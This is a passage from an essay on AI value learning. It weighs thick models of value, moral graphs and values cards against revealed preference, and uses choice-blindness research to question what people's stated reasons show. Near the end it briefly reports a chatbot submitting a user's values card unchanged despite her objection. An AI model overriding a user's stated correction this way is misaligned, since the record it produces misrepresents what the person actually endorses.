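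Their alternative is a thick model of value, which restricts what can count as a value without specifying which values people should have. They compare it to a grammar, which constrains how people form sentences but not what they say with them. The name comes from thick concepts, such as honesty, and from anthropology. A model might accept only criteria that people consider part of living well, as the values cards do. It might require a norm to have a basis in a community's actual practice, or a value to remain useful across many points of view. It might also require a new value to improve on an old one by correcting an error or reconciling two values that conflict. Respect for the listener could reconcile honesty and tact by explaining when honesty should give way.

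In a table comparing the three approaches, Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their own, thick models, are "still mostly theoretical" and have few implementations. Elsewhere they write that such models are already in use, but their most developed example, the moral graph, stops before training a model. Their proposals for markets and democratic regulation are sketches with long lists of open questions.

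A values card is also text, and although its format makes it more specific than "be helpful", a language model still has to decide what "signs of genuine curiosity" look like in a bored ten-year-old. The evidence so far shows that people like their cards, but it doesn't show that models apply them more consistently than ordinary principles.

The best argument for thick models is that a researcher can't ask about every pair of options, so she needs some idea of the value she is studying to choose which ones to ask about. To find out whether someone values integrity, she might ask about telling a painful truth or keeping a promise under pressure, but she would think of these questions only if she already had some idea of what integrity is. Edelman and colleagues conclude that learning preferences already depends on a theory of value. This seems right, and the same difficulty arose with the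 polite guest, whose norm a machine could learn only from the right baskets of fruit. But the argument shows that researchers need a theory to collect the data, and what they learn with it could still be a preference ordering.

### Whether the answers are still preferences

An arrow in the moral graph ranks one value above another in a context, so it is a comparison. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest training a reward model on the graph. For each question, a model would write one answer for every relevant value, and the designer would rank the answers by those values' positions in the graph. This would give a set of preferred and rejected answers, the same kind of data that Asha and Ben produced.

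They reply that participants judge which value is wiser, not which they like more, but they acknowledge in a footnote that the stories don't guarantee this. One participant may see that curiosity explains what was worthwhile about discipline, while another was bored at a strict school and likes the sound of curiosity. Both will answer "yes, wiser", and the graph will record the same vote.

People now rank values instead of individual replies. A ranking of two replies to a parent covers only those replies, but a ranking of curiosity above discipline can be applied to replies that nobody has written yet, if the machine can identify which of them would encourage curiosity. So the method may extend preferences to new cases much more easily while still capturing only preferences.

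Another reason a behaviourist could accept the interviews is that typing an answer and approving a card are both behaviour. If "revealed preference" covers all behaviour, then the participant who insisted on "fellow Christians" revealed a preference by choosing those words over others, and a learner could model that choice as it models her choice of groceries.

Counting what people say as behaviour is coherent, but it concedes most of what was in dispute. Samuelson wanted to do without mental states, but a machine can learn about values from an interview only if it knows what the words mean and assumes that the speaker is usually sincere. Almost everyone agrees that people learn about one another's values from behaviour in this broad sense. The interesting claim was the narrower one that observing which options people choose is enough.

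The proof by Armstrong and Mindermann also applies to what people say, since what a person would say is part of what he would do. If Leo hated chocolate and always acted against his own wants, he could also say he loved it. An interviewer rules this out by assuming that people mostly know what they want and report it honestly.

### Reasons for choices that people never made

Experiments on choice blindness cast doubt on that assumption. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that in three of the 15 trials, the experimenters used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants failed to notice 87% of these swaps at the time, and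 70% remained undetected after the experiment.

Many participants gave reasons for choosing a face they had actually turned down, and some mentioned features that only that face had. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that researchers found no significant difference between these explanations and those for real choices in measures such as certainty, emotion and detail. An interviewer therefore couldn't use confidence or detail to tell whether an answer was true.

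The effect extends beyond faces. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* cites later experiments in which false feedback reversed people's moral attitudes moments after they had stated them, and shifted their voting intentions. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people may come to like the swapped option more. In such cases, asking people for a reason has changed the preference they were asked to explain.

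Other results are less alarming, because they suggest that people who fail to object to a false record of their ratings don't necessarily adopt it. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) asked 88 people to rate 20 faces on a ten-point scale, then altered three of each person's ratings by three points. Participants missed about 41% of the changes. But when the researchers told them that some ratings were false and asked for the originals, they gave the altered rating in only 3% of trials.

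These experiments are also a problem for revealed preference. If a man will happily defend either face, his original choice may not have expressed much of a preference. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) applies this worry to the training of chat assistants, using an experiment that secretly swaps people's preferences between answers. It raises the concern that the preferences developers collect may depend on how they ask for them.

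Choice blindness also makes the approval ratings for values cards harder to interpret. When 95% of people say that a merged card represents them well, the card may be accurate, or people may accept any plausible and flattering description. Researchers could test this by giving some participants a card with one important line changed. If nearly all of them still approved, the 95% rating would be very little evidence that the original cards were accurate.

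### What a doubtful reason can add

Asking can still help even if all three objections hold, so that judgments of wisdom are preferences, speech is behaviour and people often misreport their reasons. When Ben preferred "yes" as the reply to the pupil's correct sum, the designer couldn't tell whether he cared about truth or politeness. Suppose the two motives were equally likely, and Ben names politeness when asked for his reason. If people name their real motive 75% of the time, the probability that his motive is politeness rises from 50% to 75%.

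That is far from certain, but the designer now knows what to test. She can show Ben a pupil who is wrong. Suppose, as before, that a rater who cares only about politeness agrees with this pupil 88% of the time, and a rater who cares only about truth agrees 12% of the time.

| Ben's answer when the pupil is wrong | Probability of politeness without his stated reason | Probability with it |
|---|---|---|
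| **"Yes"** | 88% | 96% |
| **"No"** | 12% | 29% |

The second choice is stronger evidence than the stated reason and can overturn it. But the designer might never have thought to include a mistaken pupil if Ben had not mentioned politeness. If stated reasons were right only half the time, they would leave the probabilities unchanged, though the designer could still use them to decide which questions to ask next.

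Asking also lets people object. Nora had no way to tell a machine that it was treating her kept promises as mistakes, because it observed only whether she helped. The woman with the "Religious Adherence" card said that it was wrong, although the chatbot still submitted it without the change she wanted. Her objection was evidence that she didn't endorse the card, and a better interviewer would have used it, though it doesn't prove that she understood her own values.
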